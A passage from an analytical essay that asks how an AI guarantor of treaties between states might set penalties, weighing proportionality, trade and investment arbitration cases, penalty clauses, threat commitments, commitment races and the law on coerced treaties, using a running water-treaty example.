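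Setting a price requires a fairly accurate measure of B's loss. To set a sanction, the guarantor has to know what the treaty requires and roughly how much A could gain. Overestimating A's gain doesn't change what A does, although very large sanctions have other disadvantages. Sanctions therefore seem to suit a guarantor that is good at reading treaties and poor at valuing losses.

### Keeping small breaches small

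Stigler's best-known objection to harsh penalties is that they can weaken marginal deterrence, the incentive for an offender not to do something worse. If the punishment for stealing a little is the same as for stealing a lot, a thief might as well steal a lot.

A flat sanction of 160 creates this problem. Suppose a landslide blocks a channel during a drought and leaves A 10 units short. A has to pay 160 anyway, so it can keep the other 90 units and save 135 without raising the penalty. If the penalty is instead 1.6 for each missing unit, A pays 1.6 and saves only 1.5 for every further unit it keeps. A still faces a penalty of 160 for keeping all the water, but it now has a reason to deliver what it can.

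Detecting every breach makes it easier to grade penalties in this way. Suppose the most that the guarantor can collect from A is 1,000. If it detects one breach in four, it has to charge the maximum for a breach that does harm of 250, and it can't charge more for one that does harm of 1,000. If it detects every breach, it can charge 250 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so A has a reason to avoid the more serious breach.

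### Four meanings of proportionality

When people say that a penalty should be proportionate, they may mean proportionate to the harm, to the violator's gain, to the violator's fault, or to what is needed to make the violator comply. The table applies each measure to the water treaty, on the assumptions that the guarantor acts when a third of the summer remains and that A saves the same amount each week by keeping the gates shut.

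| Penalty in proportion to | Normal year | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to B over the whole summer | 100 | 100 |
| A's gain over the whole summer | Just over 60 | Just over 150 |
| A's fault | Heavier | Lighter |
| Pressure needed to open the gates now | Just over 20 | Just over 50 |

A drought increases A's gain from keeping water but reduces its fault, because keeping water to save thirsty towns is less blameworthy than keeping it to save money. A drought would therefore raise a penalty based on gain and lower one based on fault. Fault also has no natural unit. The guarantor can find out whether A acted openly or lied about a broken gate, but it would need a scale to decide how much more to penalise the lie.

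The pressure needed to open the gates is lower because A already has two thirds of its saving and would give up only the rest. This pressure would end as soon as A complied, so it can't be the only consequence. Otherwise A could plan to keep the water for two thirds of every drought summer, save 100, and then give in. The estimate also depends on politics, since a government that would be humiliated by backing down might resist far more pressure than 50. If the guarantor can open the gates itself, it needs no pressure.

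### Countermeasures and Article 51

International law requires countermeasures, such as B closing its port to A's ships in spite of a trade agreement, to be proportionate. Under Article 51 of the International Law Commission's Articles, they must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the seriousness of the wrong and the rights in question. A guarantor acting under powers that A accepted in a treaty would not be taking countermeasures, but if the treaty sets no amount, Article 51 is the closest thing to a default rule.

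Article 51 starts from harm and adjusts for the gravity of the wrong, which brings in something like fault, but it doesn't mention the wrongdoer's gain. The commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* explains that the injury has a "quantitative" element and that "qualitative" factors also count, such as the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects. The International Court of Justice took this approach when it ruled on Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube. The Naulilaa arbitration of 1928 had treated reprisals as unlawful only if they were out of all proportion to the act that provoked them. The International Law Commission chose stricter wording because it feared that states would abuse a looser rule.

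The only proper purpose of a countermeasure is to induce the wrongdoer to comply, and the commentary treats a clearly disproportionate one as a sign that the state meant to punish. Proportionality is a separate limit, so a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury even if only a larger one would work. If B could impose costs of only about 100, that alone might not persuade A to give up a saving of 150. But A would also owe compensation of 100 for the lost water, so keeping the water all summer could cost A 200 in total.

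Tribunals have also asked whether a less damaging measure would have worked. In 2007, Mexico defended a tax as a countermeasure to make the United States comply with the North American Free Trade Agreement. The tribunal found the tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued that aim without impairing the agreement's protection of foreign investors. A guarantor applying this test would have to compare the penalty with less damaging alternatives as well as with B's loss.

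### The Air Services arbitration

In 1978, the American airline Pan Am wanted to fly from the US West Coast to Paris via London, where passengers would change from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727. France thought its 1946 air agreement with the United States didn't allow the change of aircraft. On 3 May, French police surrounded the plane at Orly airport and sent it back to London with its passengers still on board. The United States prepared to stop Air France's three flights a week between Los Angeles and Paris from 12 July. On 11 July, the two governments agreed to arbitrate, so the ban never took effect.

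The award appears in the United Nations' *Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978). In an advisory opinion on the planned ban, the tribunal accepted that countermeasures must be roughly equivalent to the alleged breach. It decided that comparing the airlines' losses was not enough, because the dispute also raised a question of principle. The United States had made similar air agreements with many other countries, and France's position mattered to that wider policy. The tribunal found that the ban was not clearly disproportionate, although it would probably have cost the French airline more than France's refusal cost Pan Am. Neither side had provided enough evidence for a firm answer, so the tribunal made only "a very approximative appreciation". One of the three arbitrators, Paul Reuter, accepted this approach but had serious doubts that the ban was proportionate.

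The arbitrators couldn't tell whether the United States had meant to match Pan Am's loss, speed up a settlement or warn other countries. Each aim could justify a penalty of a different size. An AI with access to the airlines' accounts could have estimated their losses much better than the tribunal did. It would have found the principle harder to value, because that depended on how important American air policy was.

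The tribunal also warned that one countermeasure can provoke another, and said that a countermeasure should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". It thought there would be no case for countermeasures if an institution could ensure some degree of enforcement. A working guarantor would probably be such an institution, so B might lose its right to retaliate and have to accept the guarantor's choice of penalty.

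### No punitive damages between states

The Commission's Articles do not provide for punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Compensation covers only the damage a state has suffered, and an apology or other form of satisfaction must not be out of proportion to the injury. In Becker's terms, this is a serious weakness when wrongs often go undetected. If B discovers one breach in four and can recover only 100 each time, A expects to pay 25 for a breach that does 100 in harm.

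A guarantor that detected and collected on every breach would solve this problem without any change in the law. A would pay 100 every time, as the deterrence formula requires. That would satisfy Posner and Sykes, but not someone who wants A to keep its promise in a drought. To ensure that it does, the guarantor would need to open the gates itself or have authority to impose a penalty that the general law doesn't provide.

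### Antigua's gambling dispute with the United States

Posner and Sykes note that few international rulings outside trade and investment deal with remedies. Trade arbitrators, however, have to put figures on losses, because WTO retaliation must be "equivalent" to the harm a breach causes. Their calculations can involve a lot of judgment, as in a dispute over online gambling.

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with about 80,000 people at the time, had licensed firms that took bets from Americans over the internet. In 2005, the WTO ruled that three US laws against such betting broke an American commitment to open its gambling market. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted the US argument that the laws were necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic firms equally when they took remote bets on horse races. When the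 United States failed to comply in time, Antigua asked for permission to retaliate.

Antigua claimed losses of $3.443 billion a year. In its *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007), the US Trade Representative (USTR) accepted no more than $0.5 million and complained that the claim was nearly four times Antigua's gross domestic product. The arbitrators set the figure at $21 million, about 42 times the American estimate and less than 1 per cent of Antigua's.

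Most of the disagreement was about what would have happened if the United States had complied. Antigua assumed the United States would have opened its whole remote gambling market, while the United States assumed it would have opened only remote betting on horse races. Both sides seemed to accept that the United States could also have complied by banning remote gambling altogether, in which case Antigua's firms would have had no sales to lose. The arbitrators did not consider a ban further because neither side asked them to base the figure on one.

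In the WTO's *United States* (2007), the arbitrators looked for a plausible or reasonable form of compliance rather than the most likely one. The majority thought Antigua's assumption was unreasonable because the United States had consistently defended its restrictions on moral grounds, so they assumed instead that it would open up betting on horse racing. One arbitrator thought that because the United States had missed its chance to comply, Antigua could choose any reasonable counterfactual, even one that produced a larger loss. It was also unclear how the United States could protect public morals while opening up betting on horses.

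The arbitrators then had to calculate the loss, and they found both sides' methods unconvincing. They complained of "shaky grounds solidly laid by the parties" and worked out their own estimate:

1. They took an industry estimate of Antigua's revenue from remote gambling and removed a fifth for customers outside the United States. On average, annual revenue from 2002 to 2006 was $304 million below its 2001 level. A rough check based on lost jobs gave $196 million.
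2. Antigua had also lost business to competitors in the region that faced the same US laws. Removing this part of the loss reduced the two figures to $164 million and $128 million.
3. Horse racing accounted for about 11 per cent of gambling revenue worldwide, which left $18 million and $14 million.
4. American spending on this kind of betting had grown by about 5 per cent a year. Allowing for growth raised the figures to $23 million and $18 million.
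5. They averaged the two figures and rounded the result up to $21 million.

If the arbitrators had used an American figure of 7 per cent for horse racing's share, the result would have been roughly $13 million. If they had counted all remote gambling, the average after the second step would have been $146 million, although competition from newly permitted American firms would have reduced that figure. An AI with records of every bet could have removed most of the uncertainty about revenue and horse racing, but it would still have had to choose between counterfactuals that gave Antigua anything from nothing to well over $100 million.

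The water treaty could raise the same problem. Suppose it lets A choose when to release the water, which is worth 100 to B in June and 40 in August. If A releases none, B's loss is 100 or 40 depending on which month the guarantor assumes A would have chosen.

Antigua also had trouble finding a way to retaliate. Almost half of its imports came from the United States, so higher tariffs would have hurt its own people. Even if Antigua had stopped all trade with the United States, American exports would have fallen by less than 0.02 per cent. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend protection for American intellectual property, such as copyrights, up to a value of $21 million a year. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Gambling Arbitration* (2007) remarked that the United States must be pretty happy with the amount.

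Ten years later, Antigua still had no settlement. According to a statement published by IP-Watch (2017), Antigua put its accumulated losses at more than $200 million and said the United States had offered less than $2 million. A penalty of $21 million a year may have been equivalent to Antigua's loss, but it was very small for the United States, and the threat of it didn't make the United States comply.

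### Wrongly found breaches

A guarantor that detects every breach may also report breaches that didn't happen, perhaps because it misreads an ambiguous clause. Such mistakes weaken deterrence, because A gains less by complying if it might be penalised anyway. If the guarantor catches a breach with probability p and wrongly penalises compliance with probability e, a penalty F deters A only if (p − e)F is greater than A's gain from the breach. In a drought, with certain detection, F must exceed 150 if there are no false findings and about 158 if there is a 5 per cent chance of one. If the guarantor catches three breaches in four and wrongly penalises compliance a quarter of the time, F must exceed 300. A less accurate guarantor therefore needs larger penalties, which do more harm when imposed by mistake.

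Large penalties can also discourage lawful acts. Suppose A wants to shut the gates briefly for repairs worth 10, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the guarantor will mistake this for a breach. With a penalty of 100, A's expected loss is 5, so it makes the repairs, but a penalty of 400 raises the expected loss to 20, so it does not. Certain detection allows smaller penalties, but this advantage depends on the guarantor also rarely mistaking lawful acts for breaches.

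The form of the penalty also matters, because the guarantor can refund a fine with interest if it later discovers a mistake, but it can't undo the destruction of a power station. It could also hold any part of the fine above B's loss until A has had time to appeal. B should probably never receive that extra money, because if it got 160 for a loss of 100, it would profit from a breach and might try to provoke one. Under the commentary to Article 51, a state that takes disproportionate countermeasures may itself be responsible for a wrong. A guarantor may have no money of its own, so the parties would need to decide who compensates A for an excessive penalty.

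### Who in the violating state pays

When a government breaks a treaty, its people usually bear much of the penalty. A fine on A during a drought might take money that would have fed its farmers, while A's ministers may lose very little. Most of those farmers had no say in the decision to shut the gates.

Penalties that fall on a country's people can be less effective if its government gives their losses little weight. Suppose A's government gains 150 from a breach and gives its people's losses only 40 per cent of the weight it gives its own gain. The guarantor would have to impose a loss of more than 375 on the population to outweigh that gain. So the less a government cares about its people, the more they would have to suffer before it complied. Penalties aimed at what the ministers themselves value, such as their foreign bank accounts or the government's vote in an international body,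 might achieve the same result with much less harm. But the guarantor would have to understand A's politics well enough to choose them.

The size of a penalty might also depend on how rich the violating state is. Friedman concluded that for many crimes the punishment, measured in money, should vary with the criminal's income, but he found it surprisingly hard to tell whether the rich should pay more or less. If the guarantor only wants A to bear B's loss, A's wealth doesn't matter, because the loss is 100 whether A is rich or poor. Wealth matters more if the penalty is meant to express blame or force A to change course.

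The Commission considered the worry that full reparation could cripple a state. Its Articles limit each form of reparation but set no general ceiling based on what a country can afford, so even accurate compensation could be more than a poor country can bear. The Articles do bar countermeasures that violate obligations protecting fundamental human rights. A guarantor that followed the same principle could seize A's gold reserves but not its money for food and hospitals. It could also let A pay over several years, though B's farmers would then wait longer for money they may need just as badly.

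## Penalty clauses and threats the parties chose

A and B can also fix a penalty when they sign the treaty. Suppose they expect a missed release to cost B 100, but agree that A will pay 500. Lawyers call this a penalty clause, an agreed payment for breach that exceeds the expected loss. It should be easy to apply for a guarantor that enforces whatever the parties agreed, because the amount is already set. But courts in many countries refuse to enforce some of these clauses, even though they generally enforce what people agree.

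### Why courts refuse some penalties

In sixteenth-century England, creditors often asked for a bond, a sealed promise to pay a large sum that lapsed if the debtor met his obligation. A man who borrowed £100 might sign a bond for £200, and he would owe all £200 if he repaid the loan late. The Court of Chancery treated such bonds as security and stopped creditors from collecting more than their loss plus interest and costs. By the nineteenth century, the common-law courts had developed a stricter rule and refused to enforce a penalty at all, so the injured party had to prove its actual loss.

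Judges have struggled to explain the rule. In the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption called it an "ancient, haphazardly constructed edifice". For the previous century, judges had mostly relied on a House of Lords case from 1915, in which the tyre maker Dunlop sued a garage. The garage had promised not to sell Dunlop's goods below the list price, and to pay £5 for each item it sold in breach. Lord Dunedin suggested four tests:

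- A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant compared with the greatest loss that the breach could cause.
- It is a penalty if the breach is a failure to pay money and the sum is larger than the amount due.
- It is presumably a penalty if the same sum applies to breaches of very different seriousness.
- It is not a penalty merely because the loss is hard to estimate in advance.

Dunlop's clause seemed to fail all but the last of these, yet the Lords upheld it. Lord Atkinson explained that Dunlop might lose nothing directly when a garage sold one tube a shilling too cheaply, but widespread undercutting could wreck its dealer network.

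The Supreme Court built on his reasoning in 2015. It asked whether a clause imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the injured party has in performance. Simply punishing the other side isn't a legitimate interest. The court upheld the clauses in both appeals. In one, Makdessi had sold control of a large advertising group and promised not to compete with it. If he broke the promise, he would lose the later instalments of the price and have to sell his remaining shares cheaply. In the other, a motorist had to pay £85 for overstaying in a free car park. According to Mondaq's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi*, the charge protected interests in keeping spaces free for shoppers and paying for the scheme.

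Under this test, A's 500 looks excessive if B cares only about its crops. But B might also want to deter A from breaching every summer, much as Dunlop wanted to stop undercutting before it spread. A guarantor applying the test would have to decide which of B's interests were legitimate and how large a penalty they could justify. The Supreme Court reduced the need for such judgments by presuming that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power know best what is legitimate, but only some pairs of states fit that description.

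The guarantor also has less reason than an English court to interfere, because a treaty's own remedies generally prevail over the default rules of international law. Even in England, the parties can sometimes avoid the rule against penalties. If A has no duty to release the water but must pay 500 whenever it keeps the water, the 500 is the price of keeping it and can't be a penalty. The courts look at a clause's substance rather than its label, but whether the rule applies can still depend on the drafting.

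Several European civil codes have a corresponding rule, and in 1978 the Council of Europe's ministers recommended that courts be able to reduce a sum that is "manifestly excessive". Reducing the 500 would give a guarantor more to decide than striking out the clause, because it would have to choose a new figure between 100 and 500 instead of falling back on B's loss of 100.

### The case for enforcing penalties

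In 1885, an American court heard a case about a widow who had ordered an $18,788 marble monument for her husband's grave. The builder had agreed to pay her $10 for every day it was late. The court refused to enforce the payment because the delay had cost her no money, although it accepted that the finished monument might have been a great comfort to her.

Goetz and Scott, in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle* (1977), use this case to argue that courts are wrong about penalty clauses. The widow valued the monument in a way no market price could measure, and she protected that value in the contract because ordinary damages would ignore it. A sum that looks like a penalty may simply cover a loss the injured party can't prove. It can also work as insurance, for which the promisor will normally charge more.

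Goetz and Scott think courts should check the bargaining process for fraud, duress and similar abuses, but should not review the agreed penalty amount. Like Ulen, they expect the parties to negotiate a release when performance would be wasteful, provided that renegotiating is easy.

Their argument is attractive for a guarantor because the states do the valuation themselves. B's government might value the river highly for reasons unrelated to crops. If it asks for a penalty of 500, A can refuse or demand more in return for the treaty. B therefore has to give something up if it exaggerates, whereas it could exaggerate a claim after a breach without giving up anything.

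An older defence of the penalty rule is that people accept harsh terms because they are too confident that they will keep their promises. This worry may be more serious for governments than for companies. A minister can accept the 500 in return for a benefit this year, knowing that someone else will probably be in office when the payment falls due. Checking for fraud or duress wouldn't catch this.

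### A clause of 500 in a drought

In a drought, the clause would make A pay 500 for keeping the water. A can avoid that payment by opening the gates, which costs it 150, so it will never pay B more than 150 to be released from its obligation. The two states therefore bargain between 100 and 150, the same range as if the guarantor compelled performance.

Any penalty above 150 would lead to the same bargain here, whether it was 200 or 5,000. If the talks fail, A releases the water and nobody pays the 500. A penalty clause can therefore have the same effect as compelled performance even if the guarantor cannot control the gates, as long as it can collect the money.

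Suppose an earthquake cracks A's dam in the spring and the reservoir drains. A has no water to release, so it can't avoid the 500 penalty, and B has no reason to settle for less. B has lost 100 but collects 500, so the earthquake leaves it 400 better off.

If this happens once in fifty years, the clause costs A an average of 10 a year, which is 8 more than compensation would cost. A can charge B an extra 8 a year for the treaty, and on average neither side loses. But A would have to pay the 500 in a year when it had lost both its dam and its own water supply. B would be buying insurance that pays five times its loss, so it would profit from any accident at the dam. That would give B, which has an army, an incentive to cause one.

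The English test might not solve this problem, because courts judge a penalty clause by the circumstances when the contract was made. B may have had an excellent reason at signing to want a large deterrent against deliberate breaches. A and B could avoid most of the trouble by limiting the 500 to years when A has the water and withholds it. If they didn't, the guarantor would have to enforce the whole sum or find a reason to excuse A.

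### Clauses that harm someone outside the deal

A penalty that both parties accept can still take money from a third party. The economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed this in 1987 with a model of a seller, a buyer and a rival who might enter the market later.

Suppose A also sells electricity to B. A year's supply is worth 100 to B and costs A 50 to produce. A third state, C, may later offer to supply B instead. Nobody knows C's cost yet, but it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Without a long-term contract, A charges 100 if C stays out. If C's cost is below 50, C can win B's business by charging just under 50.

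A now offers B a contract at a price of 75, with a penalty of 50 if B buys elsewhere. B will switch only if C charges 25 or less, because B would also have to pay the penalty. C therefore enters only if its cost is below 25. Otherwise A supplies the electricity, even when C could have done so more cheaply.

| Average gain | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 31.25 |
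| B | 25 | 25 |
| C | 12.5 | 3.125 |
| Total | 62.5 | 59.375 |

B is no worse off, so A needs to lower its price only slightly to persuade B to sign. A and B have imposed an entry fee on C, and the three states lose about 3 in total.

Later work suggests that the harm depends on the circumstances. *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* (Spier and Whinston, 1995) found that it disappears if the buyer and seller can renegotiate once the rival arrives, because they will waive a penalty that keeps out a cheaper supplier. It can return if the seller can also invest in lowering its own costs. *Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism* (Landeo and Spier, 2016) reports an experiment in which renegotiation made sellers propose the lowest penalty more often, but some still used penalties to take money from the entrant. *Efficient Exclusion* (2010) adds that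 when there are many possible entrants and entry is costly, a high penalty makes entry less likely, so the buyer and seller have less reason to want one.

The Supreme Court's test wouldn't protect C, because it compares A's interest in the contract with the burden on B. Domestic competition law can deal with some such clauses. A guarantor that could apply only the treaty between A and B would enforce the penalty and help them exploit C. To refuse, it would need a rule about harm to outsiders that distinguishes this clause from ordinary competition, which also harms rivals.

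### Threats against a party that has not agreed

A threat commitment is a binding promise to harm another party unless it complies with a demand or refrains from an act. Unlike A, which accepted the 500 when it signed the treaty, the target of a threat commitment has usually not agreed to the threatened harm.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why people want to bind themselves in this way. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it, so the target may expect them to back down. The threat becomes more convincing if the person making it gives up the ability to back down. In a game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

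Suppose there is no water treaty, and B says that it will bomb A's dam unless A releases water for free. Bombing the dam would cost B 200, mostly in flooding downstream, so A ignores the threat. If B could have a guarantor carry out the threat automatically, A would have to take it seriously and would probably give in. B would then get the water for free without bombing the dam.

Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, points out that credible commitments make threats more effective as well as peaceful agreements more stable. But she thinks threats are generally harder to make credible. Advanced AI systems may be so complex that proving one's intentions takes a lot of effort and the other side's cooperation. A state that wants a trade deal will cooperate, whereas one that expects extortion may refuse to listen. She compares the extortionist to a kidnapper, who could hardly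 hire a lawyer to draft a contract binding him to kill his hostages. Threats that rely on simple destructive devices are an exception, because others can understand the devices without much help.

A guarantor that everyone already trusted would remove much of this protection, because A would know that B's threat was real as soon as the guarantor registered it. Leskelä suggests building a few non-aggression principles into any shared system for verifying commitments, and thinks participants would on average want them because extortion destroys value. States deciding whether to set up a guarantor might well agree, though a very strong state might not if it expected to make threats far more often than it received them.

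### Binding oneself to do wrong

Some threats are not extortion. For example, B might threaten to retaliate only if A invades it. That threat seems much easier to justify than extortion, but the retaliation could still be terrible.

Gregory Kavka, a philosopher, examined the most extreme case in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), in which a country can prevent a devastating attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against the attacker's population. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong because it would kill a great many innocent people and do no good. Most people think it is wrong to intend an act you know is wrong. Kavka argued that this intention can still be right because it will probably prevent both the attack and the retaliation.

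Suppose an attack would do harm of 1,000 and retaliation would do another 1,000. Without a threat, the chance of an attack over ten years is 20 per cent, so the expected harm is 200. The threat reduces the chance to 1 per cent, so the expected harm, including retaliation, falls to 20. Committing to retaliate therefore cuts the expected harm by nine tenths, even though nothing the retaliation achieved after an attack could justify it.

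Kavka also argued that a good and rational leader might be unable to form the intention to retaliate, knowing that when the time came there would be no good reason to go through with it. To deter the attack, such a leader might have to become a worse person, for example by learning to be vindictive. Handing the decision to a machine avoids this, but the machine would still kill innocent people, and the leader who installed it would bear much of the responsibility.

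A guarantor has to decide whether to accept the commitment before any attack, because if it said it would review the retaliation afterwards, A would expect it to call off the strikes and the threat would deter much less. On these figures, a guarantor that tried to minimise expected harm would accept B's threat, but one that would never deliberately kill innocent people would reject it. B's instructions can't settle which kind of guarantor it should be, and A hasn't given it any instructions.

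### Machines that retaliate after deterrence fails

States have come close to this without a guarantor. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to launch its missiles after an American attack had destroyed its leadership. The AI systems in Moorhouse's essay for Forethought would also retaliate after deterrence had failed, even if retaliation no longer made sense. But they would be much less crude, because they could match the response to the size of the defection.

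If A and B have agreed to keep 100 missiles each and A builds three more, a system that can only destroy A's cities is a poor answer. A might doubt that B would have built a system that starts a war over three missiles. If B had, a minor breach would end in catastrophe. A scaled system could let B build three missiles as well, or disable three of A's.

Mistakes are a serious problem for all such systems. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. In the earlier example, suppose a false alarm would trigger retaliation and a response in kind, for a total harm of 2,000. The threat reduced expected harm by 180, so a chance of false alarm above 9 per cent over the ten years would outweigh the benefit. Scaled responses help too, since a system that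 responds to a doubtful signal by disabling three missiles does far less harm when it is wrong.

But scaling makes the system harder for others to understand. Leskelä notes that the great advantage of automatic devices is their simplicity, which lets others see what they will do. She also thinks that devices simple enough to verify probably couldn't represent complicated commitments. A system that can distinguish three illegal missiles from a radar error, and choose a suitable response, has to make many judgments that A can't easily predict. B's engineers might also have secretly set it to overreact. Moorhouse accepts that observing a rival's retaliation system raises the same problem as observing its weapons.

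Secrecy can ruin deterrence. Leskelä notes that the Soviet Union said little to outsiders about its system. A jointly designed guarantor would have an advantage over two national devices because both states could inspect it from the start and one system would assess each incident. It would still need a rule for the size of its response, which involves the same choices as setting any other penalty.

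### Commitment races

If the side that binds itself first wins the game of chicken, each side has a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, called this a commitment race in 2019. Each side may bind itself before it has thought carefully about its demand or learned what the other side has done.

Suppose A and B are dividing revenue of 100 from a shared dam. Each can bind itself in advance to wreck the dam unless it gets 80. If neither does, they get 50 each. If only one does, it gets 80 and the other accepts 20. If both do, they can't both get 80, so the dam is wrecked and each ends up 50 worse off than with no dam.

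When neither state can see what the other has done, there is a stable outcome in which each binds itself 30 per cent of the time. A state that binds itself then gets 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 50 = 41 on average, and one that does not gets 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41, so neither can do better by changing its behaviour. Both would have preferred the certain 50 they would get if neither bound itself, but 9 per cent of the time both bind themselves and wreck the dam.

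When commitments are visible, the first state to bind itself gets 80, so speed matters more than judgment. A could try to protect itself by committing never to give in to threats, but that commitment also depends on timing. If B has already bound itself to wreck the dam unless A gives in, A's commitment guarantees that B will wreck it.

If a guarantor registered every threat in the order it arrived, states would race to file first. The guarantor could refuse to register demands that one state makes alone. It could also have commitments take effect only after the other state has had time to respond. The delay would help the two states avoid accidental clashes, but it wouldn't make a demand for 80 any fairer.

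### Making failed threats less destructive

Some threats will still fail. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a way to limit the damage, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In their version, people who let representatives, such as AI systems, negotiate for them give those representatives new instructions. The new instructions leave everyone at least as well off as the old ones would have, no matter how the representatives would have negotiated, so nobody needs to predict who would have won.

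In the example, A and B could agree that if their demands clash, the guarantor will withhold the year's revenue and leave the dam standing. Each state would then get 0 instead of losing 50. This agreement can backfire badly, because each state will make aggressive demands more often if clashes do less damage. It is safe only if the negotiating systems keep bargaining exactly as if the dam were at stake.

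| Result of clashing demands | How often each state binds itself | Chance of a clash | Average result for each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| They lose the dam | 30% | 9% | 41 |
| They lose the revenue, and bargain accordingly | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| They lose the revenue, but bargain as if they would lose the dam | 30% | 9% | 45.5 |

The middle row is the worst for both states, even though a clash does less damage there than in the top row. In the bottom row, the two states make and resist the same threats as before and save the dam when they clash.

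This is an appealing task for a guarantor. It could enforce the agreed substitute without deciding which state deserved more, since both gain whatever happens. But making the new instructions credible is difficult. Leskelä observes that a delegate with modified goals may be as hard to verify as the state that deployed it. A's ministers would know that the dam was safe, so they might choose a more aggressive negotiator. The method also doesn't help a state that gives in to a threat, since B still gets its 80 when A backs down.

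### Consent as a filter

A guarantor needs some way to tell which commitments to enforce. The rule closest to its mandate is that it may impose a burden only on a party that has agreed to bear it. This rule would allow A's 500 but not B's threat to bomb the dam. It would also allow a treaty in which two states agree that each will suffer retaliation if it attacks the other, as well as Moorhouse's suggestion that a power could install systems that damage its own territory if it defects.

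This rule would keep the guarantor out of most extortion, but it would also exclude some threats that many people would want it to enforce. A small state might ask for automatic help if a neighbour invades, and the neighbour would refuse to consent. Almost every state has joined the United Nations, whose Charter bans aggression and recognises a right of self-defence, but membership may not count as consent. A state can accept that others may defend themselves without accepting that an AI may destroy its power stations.

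The guarantor must also decide whose consent counts. C never agreed to the penalty that keeps it out of B's electricity market. The people of A never voted on the retaliation treaty that their government signed, and children born later had no chance to. The guarantor could enforce hardly anything if everyone who might suffer had to agree, but if only the signatories count, two states can use it against a third. A workable rule might protect third states from direct attack while allowing ordinary economic losses, but the guarantor's founders would need to make that policy choice.

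Consent means little if one party obtained it by force. B could threaten to invade unless A signed a treaty accepting the 500, and A's signature wouldn't show that B had forced it. So the guarantor also needs some account of what counts as coercion.

### Nozick's baseline

The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to separate threats from offers in *Coercion* (1969). Roughly, a threat makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would otherwise have been, while an offer makes the consequences of accepting better. This requires a baseline for what would otherwise have happened, which Nozick thought could be what normally happens or what morality requires.

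Nozick's hardest example is a slave owner who beats a slave every morning. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick answered that when the two baselines differ, the right one is usually the one the recipient would prefer, which makes this a threat.

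The same problem affects the original water treaty, under which B pays A for a summer release. If the river had always flowed freely into B until A built a dam to demand money, A seems to have made a threat. If A's dam stores winter floods that would otherwise run into the sea, A is selling a useful service. If the dam has held back B's summer water for fifty years, A is making an offer by the historical baseline, but B may say that it had a right to the water all along.

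A guarantor with good records could establish what normally happens, but it couldn't determine from gauge readings how much of a shared river belongs to the downstream state. International law has principles on this, including equitable and reasonable use, but applying them means weighing both countries' needs. Using the baseline the recipient favours, as Nozick prefers, would not remove the problem, because B will nearly always favour a baseline that gives it more water.

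### Coerced treaties and peremptory norms

International law has a narrower test for coercion. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of international law in the UN Charter. In 1973, when Iceland hinted that Britain had pressured it into an agreement about fishing disputes, the International Court of Justice accepted the principle but found no evidence to support such a vague charge.

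A guarantor has to do less under this filter than under Nozick's, because this one covers only unlawful force. Some developing countries wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure too. The conference that adopted the Convention condemned such pressure in a separate declaration but left it out of the article. So if B threatened to cut off all trade unless A signed, Article 52 would not make the treaty void.

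A broader rule might void the agreements the guarantor is meant to protect. Fearon's rising and declining states, and the two powers in Moorhouse's example, make their deals partly because they fear what a stronger rival could do. If that fear counted as coercion, the guarantor would have to void both deals. Article 52 avoids this as long as neither side has made an unlawful threat. The guarantor would still need to distinguish a threat from a blunt description of the balance of power. It might also have to decide who started a war, since the Convention does not protect an aggressor from treaty obligations that result from lawful measures against its aggression.

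Article 53 makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, even when nobody has coerced the parties. A peremptory norm is a rule that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. In 2022 the International Law Commission listed examples, including the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture, and the basic rules of humanitarian law. Two governments could not validly agree that each may massacre the other's civilians after a breach. The guarantor would therefore have to reject some retaliation treaties that passed the consent test.

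The two articles apply to treaties, so the guarantor's founding agreement would need to extend them to threats that a state makes alone. They would then rule out B's plan to bomb the dam, but would probably permit a threat of proportionate self-defence against soldiers who cross the border. They would not help C, the electricity supplier, because no peremptory norm protects a supplier from a penalty clause.

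Nuclear deterrence is a harder case. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. This is close to the moral principle, which Kavka wanted to qualify, that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. But the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would always be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake, and it declined to take a position on the policy of deterrence. A guarantor that had to accept or reject a nuclear threat would be deciding a question the court left open.

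## Excusing performance when circumstances change

If the drought excuses A, its failure to release the water is not a wrong, so the guarantor has no breach to punish. It may have to leave the gates shut even though B has paid for the water. International law rarely excuses a state because its promise has become expensive, but it can excuse a state that can't keep its promise, or could keep it only by causing a disaster.

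### Five grounds for not performing

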